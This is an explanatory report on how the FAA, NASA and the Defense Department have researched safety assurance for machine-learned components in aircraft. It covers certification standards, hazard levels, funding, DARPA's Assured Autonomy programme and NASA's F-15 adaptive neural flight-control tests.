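# Research by the FAA, NASA and the US Department of Defense on assuring AI in safety-critical aircraft systems

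## How aircraft systems are approved, and why machine learning does not fit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, reported in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that focused research on assuring artificial intelligence (AI) in safety-critical aviation systems is limited. It added that the FAA, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) and the Department of Defense have each done some of this research. Assurance means all the activities and documents that justify judging a system's risks acceptable. A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people or cause serious damage.

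Engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other members of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) had reached much the same view four years earlier. They reviewed more than 150 papers for AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) and found much research on machine learning but little on assuring its safety.

The FAA found in meetings with industry that manufacturers want to use AI on aircraft first for complex algorithms and for image processing, such as a neural network that finds the runway in images from an onboard camera. Such a network is a machine-learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written requirements. The methods for approving aircraft systems all assume that written requirements exist.

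### From aircraft requirements to lines of code

FAA regulations for aircraft equipment are performance-based. The applicant must show that a system performs its intended function and introduces no unacceptable hazard. The same regulations applied when aircraft first used software, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for trained networks too. But applicants lack a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets the regulation.

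The accepted method for conventional systems starts with requirements for the whole aircraft. Designers use these to derive requirements for each system, and then for each item (a piece of software or electronic hardware). For example, an aeroplane might need to be able to land in fog without radio guidance from the ground. At the system level, the landing system might then be required to determine the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline to within a few metres. At the item level, a piece of software might be required to take a camera image and output the positions of the runway's four corners. A programmer not using machine learning would split this task into smaller steps, such as finding long straight edges and discarding those that cannot belong to a runway, and write code for each step.

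At every step down, the designer explains why the lower requirements together satisfy the higher one and records the links. A reviewer can then trace any piece of code up to the requirement it serves, a property called traceability. Verification proceeds in the opposite order, from tests of the item to tests of the system and finally of the aircraft.

### Hazard classes, failure rates and assurance levels

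How much evidence an applicant needs depends on what happens when the system fails. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current guidance for transport-category aeroplanes, which include airliners. It describes one acceptable way of meeting the regulation, and applicants may propose others. The circular has five hazard classes, each with a limit on how often a failure of that severity may happen. Each class corresponds to a design assurance level, from A to E, which determines how rigorous the development work must be.

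| Hazard class | Effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1 billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
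| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight rise in workload | About 1 in 1,000 or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards from aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking the total by adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the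 number because aircraft built under this guidance have had an acceptable safety record. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and it treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of flying, so nobody can observe such a rate before approval. For hardware, engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the way the design combines them. Software does not wear out, and its faults are mistakes present in every copy from the start. Exhaustive testing can find these mistakes in simple systems, but complex systems have too many states to test them all. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

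Safety assessments therefore give software no failure rate. AVSI points out that they assume, without stating it, that work done at the assigned level gives enough confidence to rule out a dangerous design error. Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours for level A software. The case for trusting such software rests on the discipline of the process and the service record of earlier systems.

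Four industry documents, published by the standards bodies SAE International and RTCA, set out that process. SAE's ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems as a whole, and its ARP4761 covers how to assess safety by identifying hazards, classifying them and analysing their causes. RTCA's DO-178C covers software, and its DO-254 covers electronic hardware. Engineers first assign a level to each function according to the hazard. They then assign levels to the items that carry out the function, accounting for backups and other protection in the design.

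The level assigned to the same runway network therefore depends on how it is used. If it only draws an outline on a display for a pilot who can already see the runway, a wrong outline might count as a minor failure, which means level D. If it is the only source of position for an automatic landing in fog, a wrong answer could be catastrophic, so the starting point is level A.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

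A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through another function, which in many networks replaces negative values with zero. During training, an optimisation program sets the weights by comparing the network's output for each example image with the correct answer and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference.

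With machine learning, the system still has a requirement to output four runway corners, but nobody writes the lower-level requirements beneath it. In the FAA's analysis, the trained network takes their place, and the designer can neither derive the network from the higher-level requirement nor show that it covers that requirement. An engineer could not say what purpose any one of the network's thousands of weights serves. Conventional methods can still establish that the onboard computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but they cannot trace that arithmetic to the requirement to output runway corners.

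AVSI rejects using the training images as the requirement under current practice, because a training set may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the system will meet. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Goodloe attributes the problem to the lack of what he calls an actionable specification. Formally, a program is correct if, whenever it starts in a state where a stated condition ψ holds, it ends in a state where a stated requirement φ holds. Once φ is precise, engineers also know what counts as wrong behaviour and can test for it. Goodloe asks what the specification of a hummingbird would be for a network that classifies pictures of birds. Runways pose the same problem. A person can mark a runway's corners in any one photograph, but no one can define in pixel values what a runway is under snow, in low sun or beside a parallel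 taxiway.

Some uses of machine learning avoid this difficulty. For example, engineers know how to build collision-avoidance systems conventionally, so they can state what a neural network doing that job should output. Goodloe recommends building such systems first. Perception is the hard case, but it is also where machine learning has the most to offer, because conventional programming performs poorly there.

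Machine learning also does not fit the rules on structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's structure the tests have exercised. Measuring it helps expose code that no requirement explains. If tests drawn from all the requirements leave some branch of the program unused, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage. For example, a line of code might warn the pilot if the aircraft is below 200 feet and the software has found no runway. The tests must, among other things, make each of the two conditions both true and false, and include cases with and without the warning.

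A network has hardly any such branches. The program performs the same multiplications and additions whether the image shows a dry runway at noon or an icy one at night. Three industry engineers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. One clear daytime photograph could therefore give the runway network full coverage without testing how it behaves in snow. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of branches, but Goodloe considers that target easy to reach and not very meaningful.

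Machine learning also makes safety assessment harder. Engineers use a failure modes and effects analysis to trace how each foreseeable failure of a part would affect the aircraft. They can list the ways the camera might fail, such as a cracked lens, a broken connector or a dead sensor, but the FAA warns that the network's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". A network can also give a wrong answer when every part is working, sometimes after only a slight change to the input.

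The FAA's own circular contains a partial answer to this. A system can be very complex inside and still fail in only a few ways when seen from outside. The FAA's example is equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Similarly, the runway network can miss a runway, report one that does not exist, or put a real one in the wrong place. Engineers can analyse the effect of each failure without knowing anything about the network's weights. But they cannot list the images that would cause each failure, so they have little basis for estimating its probability.

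A second copy of the network does not help much either. Two copies with identical weights produce the same wrong answer from the same image, and the regulation treats failures with a common cause as one failure. AVSI notes that current practice justifies redundancy mainly as protection against hardware faults, because it assumes the software is already good enough. This limit on redundancy may be tolerable for a level D display, but for an automatic landing it removes one of the usual ways of keeping a single fault from becoming a catastrophe.

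Conventional assurance aims to remove design errors, but engineers expect a trained network to make some mistakes even on its test data. If the runway network misplaced the runway in one image out of a thousand, conventional assurance could not use that figure, because it does not assign failure rates to software. The figure also would not convert directly into a rate per flight hour, because successive images from one approach look alike and errors may occur in several images in a row.

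### The FAA's principles for introducing AI

The FAA accepts that its existing guidance for software and complex hardware is inadequate for trained networks. Even so, the first of the roadmap's seven guiding principles is to work within the aviation ecosystem, using existing requirements, processes and methods except where they prove inadequate. The FAA also intends to adopt industry consensus standards where they suit aviation, and to address only safety, not the social questions about AI that lie outside its authority. Another principle is to avoid personifying AI. Engineers are to treat it as an algorithm or a computer, because human-like language blurs who is responsible for safe operation. In the FAA's view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, and the system's designer is responsible for what it does.

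The principle with the largest technical consequence is the distinction between learned AI and learning AI. Engineers train learned AI beforehand, and it does not change in service. The manufacturer of a runway network would train it, fix its weights and submit that version for approval. The manufacturer could later train a better version on images from airline flights, but that version would need its own assurance before it flew. Learning AI keeps changing while in operation. If the runway network adjusted its weights after each landing, there would be no fixed version to approve, and assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. According to AVSI, the practical problems include the manufacturer losing control of which configuration is flying and pilots no longer being able to rely on the system behaving as it did in their training. The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority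 and regards it as a matter for further research.

The two remaining principles concern where to begin. Under the incremental approach, the FAA and individual companies gain experience on real projects and settle the criteria for each one in an issue paper, a document that records how a novel feature will comply. The safety continuum is the FAA's name for the range of risk society accepts, which is lowest for scheduled passenger flights and highest for experimental aircraft and small drones. The FAA wants early applications where society accepts more risk, and in functions whose failure would have only minor effects. It suggests that level D may be enough for small drones, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

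A runway network would therefore start on a drone, on an experimental aircraft or as an advisory display, long before it was used to land an airliner in fog. This limits the harm from early mistakes and gives engineers operating data. It is less clear how far that experience will apply to more critical uses. The FAA asks for no calculated failure rate for minor failure conditions, and it still lists the step from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical ones as a subject that needs research.

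## Who funded the research and who carried it out

The FAA, NASA and the Department of Defense have each paid for research on machine-learned components. The FAA needs results it can turn into guidance for applicants. NASA develops methods and software tools that both regulators and manufacturers can use. The Department of Defense ran a programme called Assured Autonomy through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), its agency for high-risk technology research. The programme covered land and underwater vehicles as well as aircraft.

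### The FAA's advisers ask for a roadmap

The Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee (REDAC) advises the FAA on its research. In March 2022 its subcommittee on aircraft safety, which had just added more members from industry, reviewed the FAA's research plan for fiscal years 2022 to 2027. (US fiscal years begin the previous October.) According to *Subcommittee Report* (McVenes, 2022), the plan funded only two research activities on AI and machine learning in fiscal 2024 and left two others unfunded. The FAA also had no schedule for publishing guidance. The subcommittee thought industry needed research results by fiscal 2025.

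It recommended that the FAA publish a phased research roadmap so that companies would know in what order to expect guidance. The guidance was to cover how to approve systems at each design assurance level, how to judge different types and sources of training data, and how to update a model that the FAA has already certified. The guidance on updates would specify what the manufacturer of the runway network must do after retraining the network on images from airline flights.

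The subcommittee also wanted research on run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches an untrusted component and hands control to a trusted backup when a safety limit is near. It urged the FAA to keep sending staff to the committee through which SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing an industry standard for AI in aviation.

In June 2022 the FAA filled a new post of chief scientific and technical adviser for AI and machine learning. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page names the adviser as Trung Pham and gives his remit as research on how machine learning may be used in aviation and how to evaluate it alongside aircraft software. In its first reply to the subcommittee, however, the FAA cited a plan, running to 2045, that it was drawing up with NASA for verifying autonomous systems. The subcommittee objected that autonomy and machine learning are different subjects.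 An aircraft can fly itself using conventional software, and a machine-learning system may only advise the crew.

In *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*, Pham (2023) reproduced this objection and the subcommittee's renewed request for a roadmap. The subcommittee added that other regulators' published roadmaps were "vague, ambiguous, and not useful to the industry". Pham's schedule ran to October 2023.

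Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, records that the FAA began writing the roadmap in May 2023 and took the draft through three internal reviews and two rounds of discussion with industry. The roadmap is dated July 2024, but Pham puts its official release in August, 28 months after the subcommittee first asked for it. Pham acknowledges that the FAA drew on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) first AI roadmap, issued in February 2020, and its technical guidance, issued in December 2021.

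In October 2024 another REDAC subcommittee, on human factors, welcomed the roadmap. REDAC's *Guidance on the FY 2027 Research and Development Portfolio* (2024) agreed that engineers should not personify AI, but asked the FAA to explain that principle more clearly. Congress had also called for a technology review of AI and machine learning, in section 1024 of the FAA's reauthorisation law. The FAA (2024) lists this review among the provisions that affect its research strategy.

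Most of the supporting research is done outside the FAA's offices. In 2023 Pham divided this work according to the Overarching Properties, three properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) that the FAA and NASA have explored as an alternative basis for approving a system. Universities were to find efficient ways to compute whether a learned system satisfies the intent and correctness properties. Other government bodies were to work with the FAA on run-time assurance and safety analysis for innocuity, and companies were to study safety assurance and cybersecurity. FAA staff would then turn the results into a general certification procedure. The FAA publishes reports from its contractors through its William J. Hughes Technical Center in Atlantic City, New Jersey.

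### A few million dollars a year

The FAA funds research from three budget accounts. The account called Research, Engineering and Development pays for most of the work on machine learning in aircraft, through a programme named Digital System Safety. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Blackwell's *R,E&D Budget Status* (2024), and the later ones from the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*.

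| Fiscal year | Whole research account ($ million) | Digital System Safety ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 248.5 | 3.7 | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 255.0 | 3.7 | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 280.0 | 3.7 | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 280.0 | 5.8 | 2.1% |
| 2026 | 290.0 | 5.4 | 1.9% |
| 2027 (requested) | 165.0 | 5.5 | 3.3% |

The budget has no separate figure for AI assurance. Digital System Safety also pays for research on digital engineering and on using AI as a development tool, such as having a large language model write test scenarios. The FAA's *FY2025 Aviation Safety Research Portfolio* (2023) placed work on protecting satellite navigation from interference under the same heading. The sums in the table are therefore an upper limit on the programme's spending on assuring learned systems, and the true amount was probably well below them.

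The 2023 portfolio does show which projects were in the budget. Of its four machine-learning projects, all planned for 2024 to 2026, the FAA included two in the budget, one on generalisation (how well a trained model performs on inputs that were not in its training data) and one on moving from advisory systems to safety-critical ones. It left out the other two, on explaining a model's output and on trusting the cloud computers that train it. It also left out a project on whether safety monitors are trustworthy, a year after the subcommittee had recommended research on run-time assurance. FAA work on monitors still continued, because a contract study begun in 2021 also covered them.

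The wider account has also been hard for outsiders to check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FAA classed more than 70% of the account as safety research from 2019 to 2024 without written criteria for what counts as a safety project. The FAA adopted such criteria in February 2025, for use from its 2027 planning onwards.

The programme has fared better in recent budgets than most of the account. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting the whole account by 43%, from $290 million to $165 million, but slightly increasing funding for Digital System Safety. The programme is still running, and its planned output for 2027 includes reports on recommended practices for assuring machine learning in airborne systems.

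The programme's staff fell from the equivalent of eight full-time employees in 2025 to four in 2026. Spending on salaries fell from $2.0 million to $0.8 million, while other programme costs rose from $3.8 million to $4.6 million. So the FAA now has more money for outside research but half as many of its own people to direct it and judge the results. Staffing fell in the year the FAA began a reorganisation that created new offices for airspace modernisation and advanced aviation technologies and ended separate funding for NextGen, its earlier modernisation office.

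### NASA's work on complex autonomous systems

NASA's research was part of its System-Wide Safety project, which belongs to the Airspace Operations and Safety Program in the Aeronautics Research Mission Directorate. One of the project's technical challenges was assuring complex autonomous systems. In a 2021 talk, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat described this work from NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The researchers concentrated on neural networks trained before use on labelled examples, which the FAA classes as learned AI.

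Much of their output is software. FRET translates an engineer's written requirements into formal logic and checks whether any system could satisfy all of them at once. Prophecy looks for conditions under which a network reliably gives the desired output. SysAI tests a system statistically, and AdvoCATE helps engineers build assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

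Brat went through the objectives in EASA's draft guidance and noted which NASA tools might help an applicant meet each one. He listed no tools for some objectives, including the one on labelling training data correctly. He also identified a need that NASA had not yet begun to work on, which was to determine what characterises a failure of a machine-learned component and how to represent such a fault in a safety analysis. This gap is why a failure modes and effects analysis is so hard to do for the runway network, and engineers must be able to describe the faults before a tool that simulates their effects can help.

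By February 2024, NASA was working with the FAA on a draft standard for machine learning, and with established manufacturers and newcomers building air taxis (NASA, 2024). It also ran in-house case studies on small rovers that steer by camera. Universities take part through NASA's University Leadership Initiative, which has funded a Stanford-led team studying flight systems with learned components.

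NASA funds this work from its aeronautics budget, which was $935 million in fiscal 2025. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) proposed cutting that budget by 37%, to $588.7 million in 2026, and keeping it there through 2030. The budget also pays for airframes, engines and supersonic flight, so these totals don't show how much NASA spends on assuring machine learning.

Warwick reports in *NASA Budget Cuts Focus Aeronautics On Flight Research* that Congress rejected the cut and restored the 2026 funding in full, but that the administration then requested $609.5 million for 2027, another steep reduction. The directorate had already begun to adjust. Its head, Bob Pearce, said at the end of September 2025 that many people had left and that NASA would rely more on partnerships with industry and universities (Aerospace America, 2025). He had also regrouped its research under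 four headings, one of which is the automation of airspace and safety management. Safety research therefore keeps a place in the new structure, but it is unclear from the headings alone how much of the work on learned systems continues. Restoring the funding does not bring back experienced staff, and a specialised group like the one Brat described could lose much of its capacity if a handful of people left.

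### DARPA's Assured Autonomy

DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017 to make systems that learn, such as driverless vehicles and drones, more predictable. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, told would-be contractors that the main reason for the programme was that testing alone costs too much. He cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that testing self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

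The programme combined design-time assurance, which engineers establish before a system enters service, for example by proof or simulation, with operation-time assurance, which comes from checks that run while the system is in use. The contractors were to extend design-time assurance to larger systems, reduce the computing overhead of operation-time assurance, and join the two so that the safety case could be updated as the system or its surroundings changed. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft*, the plan allowed 18 months for initial research, 15 for improving the technology and 15 for demonstrations.

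The first phase had ended by January 2020, when DARPA (2020) reported "early signs of progress" from trials on air, land and underwater vehicles. Boeing handled the aircraft work, using a flight simulator and a test aircraft that Inside Defense identifies as a modified Cessna. According to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz, HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on an autonomous military ground vehicle, and Northrop Grumman worked with the University of Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt University on an undersea vehicle that monitors its own condition. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said at the time that the tools needed much more work before anyone could use them in the field.

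The last phase of Assured Autonomy was due to finish around the middle of 2022. In April of that year, the FAA's advisers recommended that the FAA continue its strong collaboration with Assured Autonomy and with Agility Prime, the Air Force's programme for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Agility Prime belongs to AFWERX, a part of the Air Force Research Laboratory that works with commercial companies. Neema also started a later DARPA programme, Assured Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning, which DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema* profile lists alongside Assured Autonomy.

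Defence research budgets are much larger than the FAA's. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) shows $392.8 million in fiscal 2018 for applied research on information and communications technology, a category whose aims included unmanned systems that operate safely with a high degree of autonomy. The category covers far more than assurance, so the figure does not measure the cost of Assured Autonomy. It is still more than a hundred times the FAA funding for Digital System Safety that the table shows for any year up to 2024.

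### The same companies and the same test problem

Boeing took part in research by all three agencies. It tested tools for DARPA, and its engineers worked with FAA and NASA engineers on the AVSI project that reviewed the field in 2020. For Assured Autonomy, it also developed TaxiNet, a network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft has strayed from the runway centreline. NASA researchers used TaxiNet to try out their own statistical testing tool. In March 2021 they also demonstrated AdvoCATE on a centreline-tracking example.

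The FAA's contract research also includes a centreline task. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report by three General Electric research and aerospace businesses, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical network that helps to line up an aircraft with the centreline after touchdown. Working on a common problem makes methods easier to compare, and new teams do not have to collect data and train a network first. But following a painted line is a narrow task, so a method's repeated success on it is weak evidence that the method would work for finding a runway in fog or recognising another aircraft.

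The General Electric project also shows the value of continuity. The 2026 report covers the third phase of a study that had already produced papers in 2023 and 2024. The team first built a safety argument for a level D system, whose failure would have only minor effects, and then revised the argument for a system it assumed to be level A, the highest level. A new contractor would have had to relearn much of the earlier work. The committee that advises the FAA asked for guidance on systems at different assurance levels, and applying one method at level D and then at level A is a sensible way to find out where it fails.

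The same team developed the argument, chose the case on which to test it and judged the outcome, which is a weakness. Paul and colleagues openly report scoring four candidate cases on weighted criteria, giving the top weight of 9 to publishability, to the FAA's commercial interest and to whether an AI implementation already existed. Safety criticality had a weight of 1, and existing verification evidence had no weight. These priorities are reasonable for a research project that needs to produce something, but someone looking for the case on which the method was most likely to fail would use different criteria. The report carries the FAA's standard notice that its findings are the authors' own and are not FAA policy.

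DARPA separated the roles somewhat more. According to Space Daily's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems*, evaluation teams at Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the US Army led the collaborations in which researchers tried their tools on real vehicles. University groups therefore had to make their tools work on platforms built by others. The evaluators were still part of the same programme, and the published assessment of its first phase came from DARPA, which funded it.

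People also move between the agencies and the laboratories. Neema managed programmes at DARPA until September 2022 and had been a professor at Vanderbilt, one of the universities in Assured Autonomy, since August 2020. This overlap is not evidence of favouritism, but in such a small field the people best qualified to review a project will often have worked with those who carried it out. The FAA could get a stronger check by paying a team that had no part in the work to look for faults in a finished safety argument, with access to the network and its data.

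### Twenty-one months to publication

Independent checking also depends on when outsiders can read the results. The FAA study *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It assessed assurance techniques, run-time monitoring and ways of handling failures in flight, and recommended new AI-specific standards. The report is dated June 2026, 21 months after the work ended.

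The study met the advisory committee's deadline, the end of fiscal 2025 in September 2025, but the report was published eight months late. FAA staff may well have used the findings before then, but manufacturers planning certification projects in 2025 and researchers who wanted to test the conclusions could not. Readers in 2026 also have to work out which recommendations still apply, because they are based on the state of the field two years earlier.

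Delays this long are avoidable under an FAA contract. General Electric's researchers published papers during their project, so others could see the level D argument two years before the final report on level A. This gave critics time to respond while the team could still change its approach.

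## Flight controls that learn in the air

NASA's recent research has concentrated on neural networks that finish training before the aircraft flies, but its earlier flight research included networks that kept learning in the air, which the FAA now classes as learning AI. In 2006, NASA test pilots flew an F-15 fighter whose neural networks adjusted the flight controls in flight. Williams writes in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the project aimed to get the best performance from a healthy aircraft and to stabilise one with a jammed control surface or unforeseen damage.

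Aircraft in service already use a limited form of adjustment called gain scheduling. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Engineers work out sets of gains in advance for different speeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, and the flight computer looks up the right set. Each set is fixed, so engineers can test it by conventional methods. But Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that damage can take infinitely many forms, so nobody can prepare gains for all of them. An adaptive controller instead calculates its adjustments from how the aircraft is responding.

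### How the network corrects the controller

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a conventional controller with a neural network added to it. When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model first calculates how an aircraft with good handling would respond. For example, the roll rate should climb smoothly towards a value proportional to the stick movement. The controller then decides what angular acceleration to command. In simplified notation:

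c = r + f + n

Here c is the commanded acceleration, r is the acceleration the reference model specifies, f is a correction from conventional feedback, and n is the network's adjustment. The feedback correction depends on the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

Next, the controller converts this acceleration into movements of the control surfaces. It uses a simple onboard model in which the aircraft's acceleration equals Ax + Bu. The state x contains quantities such as the rotation rates, and u contains the commands to the surfaces. The matrix A describes how the current motion affects the acceleration, and B describes how strongly each surface acts. Solving for u gives the control law:

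u = B⁻¹(c − Ax)

This works while A and B are roughly right. The F-15's stabilators, the two halves of its horizontal tail, provide most of its pitch and roll control. If one freezes, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft. B is now badly wrong, but the controller still uses it.

The network's job is to make up the difference. The F-15 had one network each for pitch, roll and yaw, and each calculated a weighted sum:

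n = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is an input, such as the pitch command or the roll rate, and each w is its weight. If a frozen stabilator halves the response to a pitch command, a weight of 1 on that command doubles it and restores the intended response. The network finds its weights by changing each one slightly, 80 times a second:

Δw = −G(ez + L|e|w)dt

- Δw is the change in the weight w, and z is the input that w multiplies.
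- e is the error signal, positive when the aircraft responds more strongly than the reference model.
- |e| is the size of the error regardless of its sign.
- G is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of learning.
- L is a damping factor, which pulls the weights back towards zero.
- dt is the time between updates, 0.0125 seconds.

Suppose the aircraft pitches up too slowly when the pilot pulls back. The command z is positive and the error e is negative, so their product is negative, and the minus sign in front of G makes the weight grow. The network then adds more pitch command, and the weight keeps growing until the error is small, so the system can correct the slow response without identifying what broke.

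The designers also restricted the learning by capping the size of the weights and giving the learning inputs dead zones, which are ranges of small error to which the network does not adapt. They set each dead zone at 120% of the errors they had seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

### What a stability proof guarantees

Engineers usually use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov to prove that an adaptive controller is stable. They look for a quantity, similar to energy, that never increases and is positive whenever the system is away from its target. If such a quantity exists, the system cannot keep moving further from its target without limit.

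A controller with one weight shows how the proof works. Let g be the gap between the weight and its ideal value, and suppose the error changes at the rate −ae + gz. The first part is the conventional feedback, with a a positive number, and the second is the effect of the wrong weight. Leaving out the damping term, the learning rule changes g at the rate −Gez. Now take V = e²/2 + g²/(2G). Its rate of change is:

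e(−ae + gz) + (g/G)(−Gez) = −ae²

The two terms containing g cancel, and −ae² is never positive. V therefore never grows, so the error and the weight both stay bounded. If the input also stays bounded, the error approaches zero.

The proof does not show that the weight reaches its ideal value. In steady flight, an error can vanish while the weight is still wrong, because the inputs carry too little information to correct it. Jacklin notes that learning needs persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying enough to reveal how the aircraft behaves. Without it, the algorithm may fit its weights to sensor noise and diverge. Engineers can add a small test signal, which makes flight less precise, or stop the learning when errors are small, as the F-15's dead zones did.

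The proof also shows that the system settles eventually, but not how long that takes, and in Jacklin's view an adaptive controller that learns too slowly may be useless for the task. It gives only a loose limit on the transient, which is the aircraft's behaviour before it settles. In the example, if the error starts at zero and the weight gap at g₀, the error can never exceed |g₀|/√G. A higher gain G should therefore make the transient smaller. But Jacklin reports that in practice high gains often cause rapid oscillations, and that fast learning can become unstable when there is sensor noise or motion that the equations leave out.

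This example leaves out time delay, among other things. Sensors, computers and actuators all take time, so a correction may arrive after an oscillating error has reversed and make it worse. The example also assumes that the control surfaces can always do what the controller commands. A surface at the end of its travel is saturated and cannot move further. The error then persists and the weight keeps growing to no effect, so it is too large when the surface can move again. The F-15's cap on weights limited this growth. Saturation was a real possibility on that aircraft because larger simulated failures left the working surfaces closer to their stops.

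A more elaborate proof can include delay and saturation, but it still depends on the model of the aircraft. Jacklin considers this a serious weakness, because damage changes the model in ways nobody knows beforehand. He also doubts that certification officials will give much credit to proofs that few engineers can follow.

Later research addressed parts of the problem. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) formally verified an adaptive controller using software that solved templates for both the assumptions and the guarantees. This makes the assumptions explicit, but somebody still has to show that they hold for a damaged aircraft. Another design, L1 adaptive control, separates the speed of learning from the robustness of the controller. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, describes it as offering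 guaranteed stability and fast adaptation, within the limits of the hardware. NASA has flown it on a small unmanned model of a commercial aircraft.

### The F-15 flights

NASA's aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with two extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. The neural networks ran on a single research processor with no backup. The flight-critical computers had four redundant channels and contained limits and safety monitors, so engineers could test the networks without relying on them for safety.

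To simulate a failure, the flight computer froze the left stabilator at its trim position, which is the setting for steady flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating below 4 counts as good handling. Both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for fine tracking, the task of holding an exact position. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these fine-tracking ratings with the simulated failure:

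| Position of frozen stabilator | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5 on first attempt, 3 on second | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The networks brought no consistent improvement. When pilot A flew with the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, the network made the aircraft more responsive in pitch, according to both the pilot and the measurements. It also cut the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands by about 30% in that test. But in two of his three tests, pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rocking.

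The engineers found the cause by recording the final weights and holding them constant in a mathematical model of the aircraft. One weight in the pitch network fed roll motion into the pitch command. This reduced the pitching that occurred when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but it also distorted the roll response. For the failure at 2 degrees, changing one weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50 restored normal roll behaviour in the model. The roll network never made this change in flight because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating.

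A smaller dead zone would let the network respond but also make it more sensitive to minor errors. The fault would have been hard to find by examining each network separately, because the pitch network created the problem and only the roll network could correct it. The final weights also differed between flights, so the same software and the same type of failure could leave one pilot with a normal roll response and another with an oscillation.

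These tests were a small sample, with two pilots, one flying task and mostly one run for each condition. The pilots were also adapting. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 on his second attempt, and the engineers found that pilots unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to counter the unwanted roll. This left less for the network to improve and changed the inputs it learned from.

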